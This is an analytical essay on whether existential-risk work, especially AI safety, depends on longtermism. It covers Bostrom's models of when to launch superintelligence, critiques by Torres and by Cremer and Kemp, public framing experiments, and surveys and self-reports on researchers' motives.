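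Suppose, for example, that each year the AI runs permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner should then stop running it once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption at the start. That figure rises as people get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less while they still value being alive.

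| How extra consumption loses value | Best running time | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling is worth as much as the last | 40 years | 33% |
| Every doubling is worth half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 4% |
| Every doubling is worth a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 years | 2% |

The first planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people about 55 times richer. The second stops when people are about 57% richer. The planners disagree only about how much a rich person gains from becoming even richer, and economists don't agree on that either.

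Extra years of life need not lose value in this way, since someone who is already rich may still want to live longer. If the AI would double everybody's remaining years from 40 to 80, the expected-years rule allows a risk of 50% even if nobody becomes richer. The second planner might then accept a far larger risk than she would for money alone.

### Young people and old people

Bostrom recognises that the old and sick should prefer an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one. However, his main models give everybody the same 2.5% yearly chance of dying, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years but puts far too many of the deaths in the near future.

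Suppose the risk is 20% and another year of research would cut it to 18%. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying during that year, while a healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07% chance.

| Person | Chance of surviving the launch now | Chance of living another year and surviving it then |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 | 80% | 77.9% |
| With Bostrom's average death rate | 80% | 80.0% |
| Aged 20 | 80% | 81.9% |

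The 80-year-old should want the launch now. The 20-year-old should wait, and she has good reason to keep waiting for many years, because her chance of dying stays low well into middle age.

The whole population is closer to the 20-year-old. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the eight billion alive. That is less than a third of the rate in his model. If everyone waits a year, the share who survive to benefit rises from 80% to 81.4%, and a second year raises it to about 82.5%. With realistic death rates, people alive today should therefore wait several years in this case instead of eight months, but they would still launch much sooner than a longtermist.

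Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off brings the date forward again, because the sick and the old have the least to lose and the least time to wait. He argues that the opposing view, that nobody gains much from living beyond about seventy, confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it. If that view were right, the best delay would be significantly longer. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly wanted to go on living, but the study doesn't show how much risk to their grandchildren they would accept for another thousand years of life.

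### Discounting and the odds of a long life

The 97% figure is based on the assumptions that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, and that a successful AI would certainly give them 1,400 years. Relaxing either assumption greatly lowers the acceptable risk.

The present value of a life is 1 divided by the sum of the yearly death rate and the yearly discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The table applies this rule to someone with 40 years left who must choose between launching now and never launching. In cases where a successful launch gives her only a chance of a long life, she keeps her 40 years if she doesn't get the longer one.

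| What a successful launch offers | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% | 44% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years | 77% | 7% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years | 25% | 0.8% |
| 60 years for certain | 33% | 15% |

Without discounting, a 1% chance of a very long life is enough to justify a 25% risk of death. Most of the expected value comes from a small chance of an enormous gain, as it does in many longtermist estimates, where the gain is an enormous future. Someone who distrusts this reasoning in longtermist arguments should distrust it here too.

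AI might also improve life in other ways. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the 44% in the first row would rise to 72%. People who are poor or in pain now would gain more from this than people who are comfortable.

The benefits might also go to very few people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked whether the gamble would still be worth taking if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires could afford to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, which would justify a risk of only about one in 80,000.

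Other medical progress weakens the case for hurrying, because people could live longer while they wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. Postponing AGI for 50 years might then make sense, because fewer people would die during the delay than now die in ten years. Critics objected that he did not estimate how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. He replied that progress on longevity had been slow, though AI systems short of superintelligence might speed it up.

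### Taking the risk on behalf of others

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. But surgery normally endangers only the patient, who can refuse it, whereas launching a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who would rather live an ordinary lifespan than gamble for a longer one. A 20% chance of killing everyone amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, and hardly any of the people put at risk would have agreed to it.

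One of Bostrom's footnotes says that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter pointed out that, under the simple model, killing 97% of humanity for certain would then count as an improvement if the remaining 3% gained slightly more years of life in total than the others lost. He thought almost everyone would find this horrifying. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what increases life expectancy, and that taking even a very high risk may increase it without being acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people might differ morally from letting a technology develop. That distinction seems reasonable, but it is a weaker defence for a company that knowingly launches a system with a high chance of killing everyone.

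Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the models leave out much of what living people want, including for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said that he was only studying one part of a more plausible moral view. He had argued in the paper that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, because people who want to protect their grandchildren by waiting may also have parents who can't wait. But nothing similar offsets concern for humanity's survival, which he left out of the models.

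Even a modest concern for future generations would make people wait much longer. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait before launching if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait increases from eight months to eleven years, by which time the risk is about 6%. Their life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

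The commenter habryka went further and compared the paper's moral stance to that of someone willing to kill anyone who stood between him and a longer life. He argued that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the species on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care far more about their current citizens than about all the people who might ever live. Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The surveys by Schubert, Coleman and their colleagues support him on this point, since most participants said extinction would be bad.

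Some living people also fear outcomes worse than death. One commenter worried that a few powerful people would control a superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models don't include this possibility. The medical advances that make AI attractive would make such a regime worse, because people could suffer under it for centuries.

### Supporters of faster AI

In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that appealing to people's own survival could lead them to support faster AI development. Telling people that AI might kill everyone they know is a weak argument for delay if they think everyone they know will die anyway and AI might prevent those deaths.

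Some people now make this argument in public. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* praised the paper and wrote that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He rejected a longtermism that treats those people's interests as negligible. But he admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so he and the people who want a pause disagree about the danger as well as about ethics.

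The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted the abstract of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) in February. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection is partly personal, since he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and the commenter both appeal to the lives of people alive today, but they reach opposite conclusions about how fast to build AI.

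These examples fit MacAskill's warning, but we can't tell from them how many people have changed their minds for this reason. Another commenter doubted that concern for living people explains much of the race to build AGI, and thought profit, prestige and competition between companies explained it better.

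## Which criticisms of longtermism also reach existential-risk work

Some critics think existential-risk work shares the faults of longtermism. If they are right, people who give no special weight to the far future should be suspicious of the work, even when its supporters say they only want to protect people alive today.

The philosopher Émile Torres made this case in a 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. It begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the field, that climate change will not be an existential risk unless warming runs out of control, as it probably did on Venus. Torres argues that only a longtermist would find climate change unimportant because of this distinction. Rising seas and heat may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050, but a longtermist would see that as a tiny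 number compared with everyone who might live in the next million years. Torres had once been a longtermist and had written a book defending the general idea. In October 2021, in *Against longtermism*, Torres called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

### The argument from the field's origins

The strongest argument for treating longtermism and existential-risk reduction as the same thing is historical. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and defined it partly by the loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026), connects this definition to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Crary argues that the potential he wanted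 to protect was humanity's chance to become posthuman. In 2003, in *Astronomical Waste*, he gave a utilitarian argument for making such risks the top priority because so many people could live in space.

Tallinn and Elon Musk admired these ideas and gave large sums to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In 2015 Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded.

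In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, extended the argument to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why people want to build such systems. Gebru and Torres trace the motive to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. On their account, people who warn about superintelligence belong to the same tradition as people racing to build it, because both expect the right kind of superintelligence to bring about a utopia.

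In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders follow conversations in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

Early arguments for reducing existential risk also didn't rest only on the far future. *Astronomical Waste*, by Bostrom, discussed the interests of people alive now, and Posner's 2004 case relied on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In any case, whether an engineered virus could kill billions of people doesn't depend on who first raised the concern.

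A field's origins can still affect what it works on. Longtermist founders might neglect nuclear war or climate change, or spend money on refuges that do little for anyone alive today. Funding can also discourage criticism. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critical paper in 2021, they reported losing friends and collaborators, partly in arguments over whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. The historical argument is therefore a good reason to check the field's priorities against the interests of living people, but not to abandon the field.

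Some of Torres's evidence is weaker than it appears. Torres quotes Bostrom as writing that priorities "number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk, but leaves out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. In practice they are not equal, because saving a life in a poor country costs much less. As a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to charities for the global poor.

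Torres could answer that politicians may ignore such qualifications. Torres cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who worries about what a leader persuaded by Bostrom's arithmetic might do. Shulman and Thornley raise a similar concern in their overshoot argument. The concern applies mainly to people who decide everything by the number of future lives.

Torres's own position is compatible with much existential-risk work. Torres thinks we should care about people equally whenever they live, and make sacrifices for those who will be alive centuries from now, but rejects the idea that we should bring vast numbers of extra people into existence. Torres sees nothing wrong with humanity dying out if everyone freely chose not to have children, but thinks extinction would be bad in most cases because of the suffering involved. Someone with these views has good reason to want to prevent a pandemic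 that could kill everyone.

### Cremer and Kemp's alternative

Cremer and Kemp worked at the field's main research centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote their critique, *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the study of global catastrophes "vital" in their first sentence, then argue that the way people study them is not yet good enough and may even increase the danger.

In a revised version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible). They credit this approach with establishing the field but think few people share its values.

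They illustrate the problem with a future in which humans live sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Most people would surely consider it much better than extinction, and someone who cares only about the present generation has no reason to regard it as a disaster.

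Ord's definition avoids this by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He proposes that we first make the world safe and then take a long time to decide what we want. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify every threat to our potential before deciding what that potential is. A transhumanist may regard slower technological progress as a threat, while somebody who fears new weapons may welcome it. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, including extinction.

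Cremer and Kemp's solution is to separate ethical questions, such as how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having, from the mostly scientific questions of what causes global catastrophes and what makes extinction more likely. The usual definitions combine them. Two epidemiologists can agree about how a virus would spread even if one cares about the next million years and the other only about her patients. Cremer and Kemp add that journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

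This separation works well for research, but a government still has to decide how much to spend, and for that it needs some view about whose lives count. Cremer and Kemp want to make such decisions more democratic. They worry particularly about proposed solutions that could themselves be dangerous, such as the extreme surveillance Bostrom discusses as a way to stop people from using destructive technologies. A parent who fears a pandemic next year might accept a surveillance state without being a longtermist, so public control would be needed even if nobody held longtermist views.

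They also think researchers should ask how much warming adds to the overall chance of extinction, rather than whether climate change is "an existential risk", because disasters interact. Warming could, for example, weaken governments that then have to deal with a war. This is advice about how to do existential-risk work better, and a researcher with any moral view could follow it.

### What each objection applies to

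We can sort the main objections by asking whether they still matter when only people alive today count.

| Objection | Longtermist case | Present-generation case |
|---|---|---|
| It is no loss if possible people never exist | Removes much of the value of preventing extinction | No effect |
| Nobody can predict the far future | Serious | Little effect |
| Tiny chances of vast gains should not decide everything | Serious, especially for the largest estimates | Usually little effect |
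| The risk estimates are unreliable | Serious | Serious, and often more damaging |
| Nobody knows how to reduce the risks | Serious | Serious, and often more damaging |
| The work may increase the danger | Serious | Serious |
| The work distracts people from present harms | Serious if true | Serious if true |

Torres gives an example that combines the first and third objections. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is as good as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk by that tiny amount, and says they would have to flip a coin.

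Most people would press the first button, and so should anyone who counts only the living. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in 100 million, and with eight billion people alive, the second button saves

8 billion ÷ 100 million = 80

expected lives. It would have to reduce the risk by one in 8,000 to match the first. The example is awkward for longtermists, but the present-generation case never implied that the two buttons were equal.

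Counting only the eight billion people alive today also keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the calculation. If a project has less than one chance in eight billion of preventing extinction, it saves less than one present life in expectation. A longtermist can still justify such a project by assuming a larger future, an option that isn't open to someone who counts only the living. The exception is the gamble on curing ageing, because a small chance of living for 1,400 years can again outweigh everything else.

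Predicting the far future matters less to existential-risk work than to longtermism, for a similar reason. A longtermist has to judge whether the survivors of a nuclear war would ever rebuild, and whether a better institution would last for centuries. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to tell existential catastrophes from recoverable ones. A government that wants to save its current citizens doesn't need to tell them apart, because recoverable catastrophes also kill people.

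Existential-risk work can't avoid the problem of estimating risk over the next ten years. Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed methods for estimating the likelihood of existential catastrophes. They found that different methods suit different purposes, but that people in the field often cite numbers from badly applied methods when better ones exist. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord's estimate for AI in particular, which they say relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers that may be weak evidence about the danger. Shulman and Thornley use the same estimate in their cost-benefit case, so the criticism applies to them too, even though they don't count future generations.

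Errors in these estimates may weaken the present-generation case more than the longtermist one. Suppose a programme's supporters claim it lowers extinction risk by one in a million, and a health charity could save 1,000 people with the same money. On that claim, the programme saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, eight times as many as the charity. If it achieves only a thousandth of the claimed reduction, it saves eight, far fewer than the charity. A longtermist who expects 10¹⁴ future people would still credit the programme with 100,000 lives and choose it over the charity, although Thorstad's model shows how continuing danger could shrink that margin.

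If existential-risk work makes a catastrophe more likely, the size of the future does not help justify it. Longtermists should then be even more alarmed than everyone else, because they also have to count the additional future lives as losses.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

The charge of distraction became prominent as politicians began to discuss AI and extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates such risks, quotes their editorial and a *Washington Post* piece that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical".

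The charge does not depend on anyone's reasons for worrying about extinction. If a regulator spends all her time on superintelligence and ignores biased hiring software, the people the software rejects are harmed just as much whether she is worried about her own children or about people in the year 30,000.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the steps in one version of this argument, which holds that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, attracting investment and drawing attention away from current problems. The release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, people might pay more attention to current harms as more of them used AI. The paper also points out that AI companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

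Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or described its possible benefits.

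Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry, so more worry about extinction leaves less for present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's result is weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant reading headlines can worry about two problems at once, while a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented present harms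 harder to see. To test that, researchers would have to follow budgets and official agendas over several years.

The two concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, software that spreads false medical advice hurts people now and could make a deadly pandemic harder to stop. Work on that problem should appeal to both sides.

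### How the public reacts to the labels

Supporters of existential-risk work might avoid some of this criticism by not calling themselves longtermists. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) reports three pilot studies relevant to whether this would make the public like them better.

In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated several ideas connected with effective altruism. Some saw only the names, some only descriptions, and some both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and participants chose it as their least favourite idea more often than any other. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three groups. The researchers gave it the same description as "existential risk reduction", a field that tries to prevent pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technologies from endangering civilisation.

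In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated both broad ideas and specific causes. They rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction highest, and longtermism lowest by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the next lowest item, over longtermism. Participants were also least interested in learning more about longtermism.

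The remaining study tested milder and more controversial descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 Americans. One description of pandemic work mentioned strengthening health systems, and the other mentioned man-made diseases that could destroy humanity. Participants liked the two about equally. So talking about the end of humanity doesn't always put people off, but the study doesn't show whether it makes them more willing to pay.

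The researchers warn against relying too much on these pilots, which were too small to detect any but fairly big differences. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to longtermism, because it was described as an abstract moral claim about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the descriptions of risk reduction named dangers people already fear. People might respond much better to a longtermist who talked about grandchildren and pandemics.

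Earlier tests by the same group support that guess. In his 2022 reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill listed the three messages that had done best. One was that COVID-19 showed the need to prepare for other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another was that a danger unlikely in any one year could well affect one's children or grandchildren. The third was about securing a good future for our grandchildren and their children. All three could appeal to a longtermist, but none requires caring about people a million years from now. MacAskill also reported that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" were more popular than "existential risk".

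In those earlier tests, participants said how much the government should prepare for about ten different dangers, and AI came last, whereas AI safety was among the favourites in the 2024 British study. People may have changed their minds in between, but the questions were also different, and someone can like the idea of safe AI without wanting the government to put it ahead of pandemics.

Even people who follow these debates are often wrong about what the public will like. Users of Manifold, a website for betting on future events, predicted six of the 2024 results and got four wrong, though they correctly expected Americans to prefer the term "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

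### Promoting goals or means

MacAskill also defended the longtermist label with his advice to promote goals rather than means. He gave two examples of campaigns that promoted a means and went wrong. People told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens. In the 1970s, environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power, and many still opposed it after climate change had made clean energy urgent.

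A volunteer who works on existential risk only because she fears dying in an AI catastrophe may see no reason to help prevent a lasting dictatorship that would begin after her death. But MacAskill acknowledged that some people are more certain of the importance of AI than of longtermism, and he favoured trying both messages to see which caught on.

A commenter replied that longtermism does little to persuade people to work on AI risk. They still have to be convinced that AI is dangerous, and once they are, they may not need longtermism, so starting with it means winning two arguments instead of one. This seems right if the aim is to recruit people for AI safety now. MacAskill's advice makes more sense for a movement that expects its priorities to change and wants its members to adopt the new ones.

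### Is it honest to leave out future people?

Lifland objected to leaving out longtermism for a different reason. By his estimates, existential-risk work was not clearly the top priority if only people alive today are counted, so he thought it somewhat dishonest to tell potential recruits that it is the top priority with or without longtermism. He felt this most strongly about people who might spend their careers on the problem, less strongly about donors, and least about policymakers.

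Alexander thought that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should admit it. But with other audiences, he preferred to talk only about the threat to their own lives, so that any argument would be about whether the threat is real.

The two positions are easier to reconcile once we consider what the speaker is recommending. An adviser who tells a minister that a pandemic programme's benefits to living citizens justify its cost can defend that claim without mentioning future generations, even if she privately cares about them more. But if she tells a student to work on AI safety instead of malaria without mentioning future generations, and her own estimates favour AI safety only when future people count, she leaves out the premise her advice depends on. A student who doesn't share that premise might choose differently.

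Fear for her own life is a particularly bad reason to give the student for working on existential risk. Lifland pointed out that someone who cared only about herself or her family would probably do better to enjoy her time than to work on AI alignment. The student needs to care about strangers, and she deserves to know whether the argument also requires her to care about people who don't exist yet.

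Benjamin Todd suggested opening with the near-term danger and bringing in future generations a few steps later, as a further reason to make reducing it a priority. Lifland proposed much the same order. This order does a campaigner little harm, and leaving out future generations could do more. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres quotes an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who worried that the movement might lose credibility by seeming not to take climate change seriously enough. Torres took this as a sign that longtermists would talk about the climate as marketing. A campaigner who speaks only of people alive today, and later turns out to have been thinking mainly of the far future, invites the same suspicion.

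## What is known about the motives of people in the field

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on existential risk, so any claim about their motives depends on who is counted. Researchers have studied effective altruists the most, but many of them work on global poverty or animal welfare instead. Only some AI safety researchers are effective altruists. Some staff at AI companies joined to make AI safe, and others joined to build it. Biosecurity and arms-control specialists often work for governments or laboratories, and a few academics work at risk centres like the ones where Cremer and Kemp wrote their critique.

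Arms control is much older than longtermism. Governments began signing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, 45 years before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism". The diplomats who negotiated those treaties can't have got their reasons from the longtermist movement, though they may well have cared about later generations. The United Nations Charter of 1945 opens with a determination "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war", which a diplomat can take seriously without calculating the value of a small chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives.

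AI safety has closer ties to longtermism. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), effective altruism, which treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced the field's direction. But not everyone in the field need share the movement's motives. Interest in the problem and good pay may lead a machine-learning graduate to work on something that effective altruists made prominent.

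### Agreeing with longtermism and relying on it

Suppose two AI safety researchers both agree that the long-term future matters most. If they stopped believing this, one would move to malaria research, while the other would stay because he thinks AI may kill his children. Both would tell a survey that they agree with longtermism, but only the first researcher's choice of work depends on it.

If 60% of a group accept longtermism, the share who work on existential risk because of it could be anything from zero to 60%. The share could be even higher if the survey defines longtermism too narrowly. For example, a weak longtermist may reject the statement that the far future matters most, yet work on AI safety only because she gives future people some weight.

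About 1,850 people rated causes in Rethink Priorities' latest Effective Altruism Survey, from 2024. In spring 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for the technology company AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk polled attendees, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. The table shows the question in each survey that comes closest to asking about motives.

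| People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 (Rethink Priorities) | Is the impact of our actions on the very long-term future the most important consideration in doing good? | Neutral on average, with one cluster agreeing and another disagreeing |
| Effective altruists active in a particular cause, 2024 (AE Studio) | Should longtermist causes be the primary focus of effective altruism? | About 25% agree and 45% disagree |
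| Alignment researchers, 2024 (AE Studio) | Do you support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development? | More than 60% agree |
| AI experts, 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Should the field put more or less into making a surviving future better? | Somewhat more (+0.5 on a scale from −2 to +2) |

None of these questions is about people's decisive reason for choosing their work. The questions about slowing AI development and about catastrophic risks do not mention future generations. Someone could want to slow AI down to protect people in the distant future or to protect their own children.

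AE Studio also found that most people in both of its samples were very patient about money, preferring a larger sum later to a smaller one now. The company's researchers thought this made sense for longtermist thinkers. But someone who will wait a few months for a larger payment shows concern for her own future, which is little evidence of how she regards people who will live after her.

### What the answers suggest

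Effective altruists disagree about which causes to prioritize as well as about longtermism. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of the respondents wanted every cause on the list to get significant resources. AI risk and global health ranked highest, with about 70% of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority.

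People who agreed with the statement about the long-term future gave higher priority to AI risk, but not noticeably higher priority to biosecurity or nuclear security. This fits the earlier comparison of priorities, in which pandemic defence ranked high on both lists and nuclear war ranked lower for longtermists. The result suggests that longtermism matters more to support for AI safety than to support for biosecurity or nuclear security, at least among effective altruists.

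A reader of the results asked why anyone would classify AI risk as a longtermist cause, since many people in the movement expect the danger within ten years. One of the survey's authors replied that people who rated AI risk highly also wanted to give almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. This is weak evidence, because the survey labelled the category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who wanted to stop AI from killing her family would have put the money there. The author also cited a link between supporting AI safety and agreeing with the statement about the long-term future, which is more informative.

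However, the link is only moderately strong. In earlier survey data, agreement with the statement had a correlation of 0.46 with preferring longtermist causes to near-term ones, and so accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those preferences. The correlation also doesn't show which came first. Some people may have chosen AI safety because they were longtermists, but others may have picked up longtermism from colleagues after they started in AI safety. Rethink Priorities has also warned that people may favour "longtermist" causes for reasons unrelated to the far future, such as being more willing to act on speculative evidence.

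AE Studio initially described the effective altruists it surveyed as lukewarm about longtermism. A Rethink Priorities researcher objected that the movement was divided rather than lukewarm, and that its most engaged members prioritised longtermist causes. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents wanted 39% of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among everyone else. The two organisations asked different questions of different samples, and someone who personally favours AI safety may still not want it to be the whole movement's main focus.

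AE Studio also asked the effective altruists it surveyed to guess how the others would answer. They predicted that more than 40% would want longtermist causes to come first, but about 25% did. People in the field thus seem to overestimate how longtermist their colleagues are, which is a reason to be cautious when one of them explains what "most of us" believe.

The 2026 summit poll gives some indirect evidence about leaders' motives. Someone who cares only about living people has little reason to spend more on improving how the future goes if humanity survives, so the support for this work suggests that many of those present care about the far future. Some comments suggest the same. One respondent would not count it as disempowerment if humans as we know them were gone but human preferences still had a major influence. That would be an odd view for someone who mainly wants to keep present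 people alive.

But these leaders may not be typical of the field. A commenter estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

Some people in the field have said that they rely on longtermism, and others have said that they do not. The surveys leave open whether those who rely on it are a small minority of AI safety researchers, a large majority, or anything in between.

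### What people say about themselves

Nanda gives the clearest account of working on AI safety without relying on longtermism. When he wrote it, he had just joined Anthropic and was working full time to reduce existential risk from AI. He described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and "vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views". He gave people alive now somewhat more weight than people in the near future, and much more than people in the distant future. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists made basically no important difference to what he should do.

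Nanda gives future people some weight, so his account does not show that concern for the living alone would be enough to justify his job to him. But he clearly doesn't need to assume an enormous future to justify it. He also says that even a temporary collapse of civilisation would be terrible, and that the distinction between collapse and extinction matters less to him than to a longtermist.

He says that, day to day, he finds it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the approval of people around him than from thinking about small chances of disaster. He likes spending time with effective altruists partly because they make AI safety feel exciting and high-status. So someone may choose a career because of an argument about billions of lives, but be motivated each day by enjoying the research and having friends who admire it.

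An organiser of an effective altruism group at Microsoft gave a more self-interested account on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that he worried about existential risk mainly because "I don't want myself or the people I care about to be harmed", rather than because of trillions of unborn people or even the billions alive today. He thought the same was true of most people who fear the end of the world, and he wanted a movement against extinction that they could join without changing their moral views.

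One commenter replied that self-interest can't justify a career in the field, since one person's work hardly changes their own chance of survival. The commenter also said that we call people who work on climate change altruistic even when they expect climate change to end in disaster. Lifland agreed, but added that some productive alignment researchers seemed to be motivated by fear for themselves and their families. He thought this was probably fine as daily motivation, even though only altruism could make the career choice rational.

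Others in the field give longtermist reasons. Howie, who works on existential risk, commented on Lifland's essay that he found global poverty and animal welfare more intuitively motivating, and that his experience when he changed careers was probably more relevant to them. He therefore needed a pretty strong case for existential-risk work before he would spend his career on it, and the number of future people was an important part of that case.

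Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned about superintelligent AI for many years, are harder to classify. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody on Earth. Their central argument is about what AI would do, and a reader who accepted every step could fear the result for the sake of people alive today or of future generations.

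### If humanity had only a thousand years left

One way to tell whether people rely on longtermism or only agree with it is to ask whether they would do the same work if they knew that humanity would end in 1,000 years. A longer future was not essential to the choice of those who would carry on, but those who would stop were probably counting on it.

Howie answered on Twitter that he probably would not be working on existential risk in that case. Lifland quoted the reply in his essay and took it as a sign of pessimism about how much the work achieves. About 130 billion people would still be born before the end, or sixteen for every person alive now. Using the earlier figures, a donor who counted all of them could pay about twice Todd's highest price for AI safety before a health charity became the better choice.

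Howie then said he wasn't sure he still endorsed his answer and asked people not to put much weight on it, because he had given it about as much thought as he would give a tweet. He was more comfortable saying that he probably wouldn't do the work if the future would hold only ten times as many beings as there are today. At present birth rates, humanity would reach that number in about 600 years. He also thought the next thousand years might matter far more if they contained huge numbers of conscious digital minds.

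He denied that he was especially pessimistic about reducing the risk. He rated the alternatives more highly than Lifland did, partly because he gave more weight to the suffering of farmed chickens. He was also predicting what he would do, which depended partly on his skills and feelings, rather than what he ought to do. A person's answer to the test can therefore reflect their view of alternatives such as chicken welfare campaigns as much as their view of the far future's importance.

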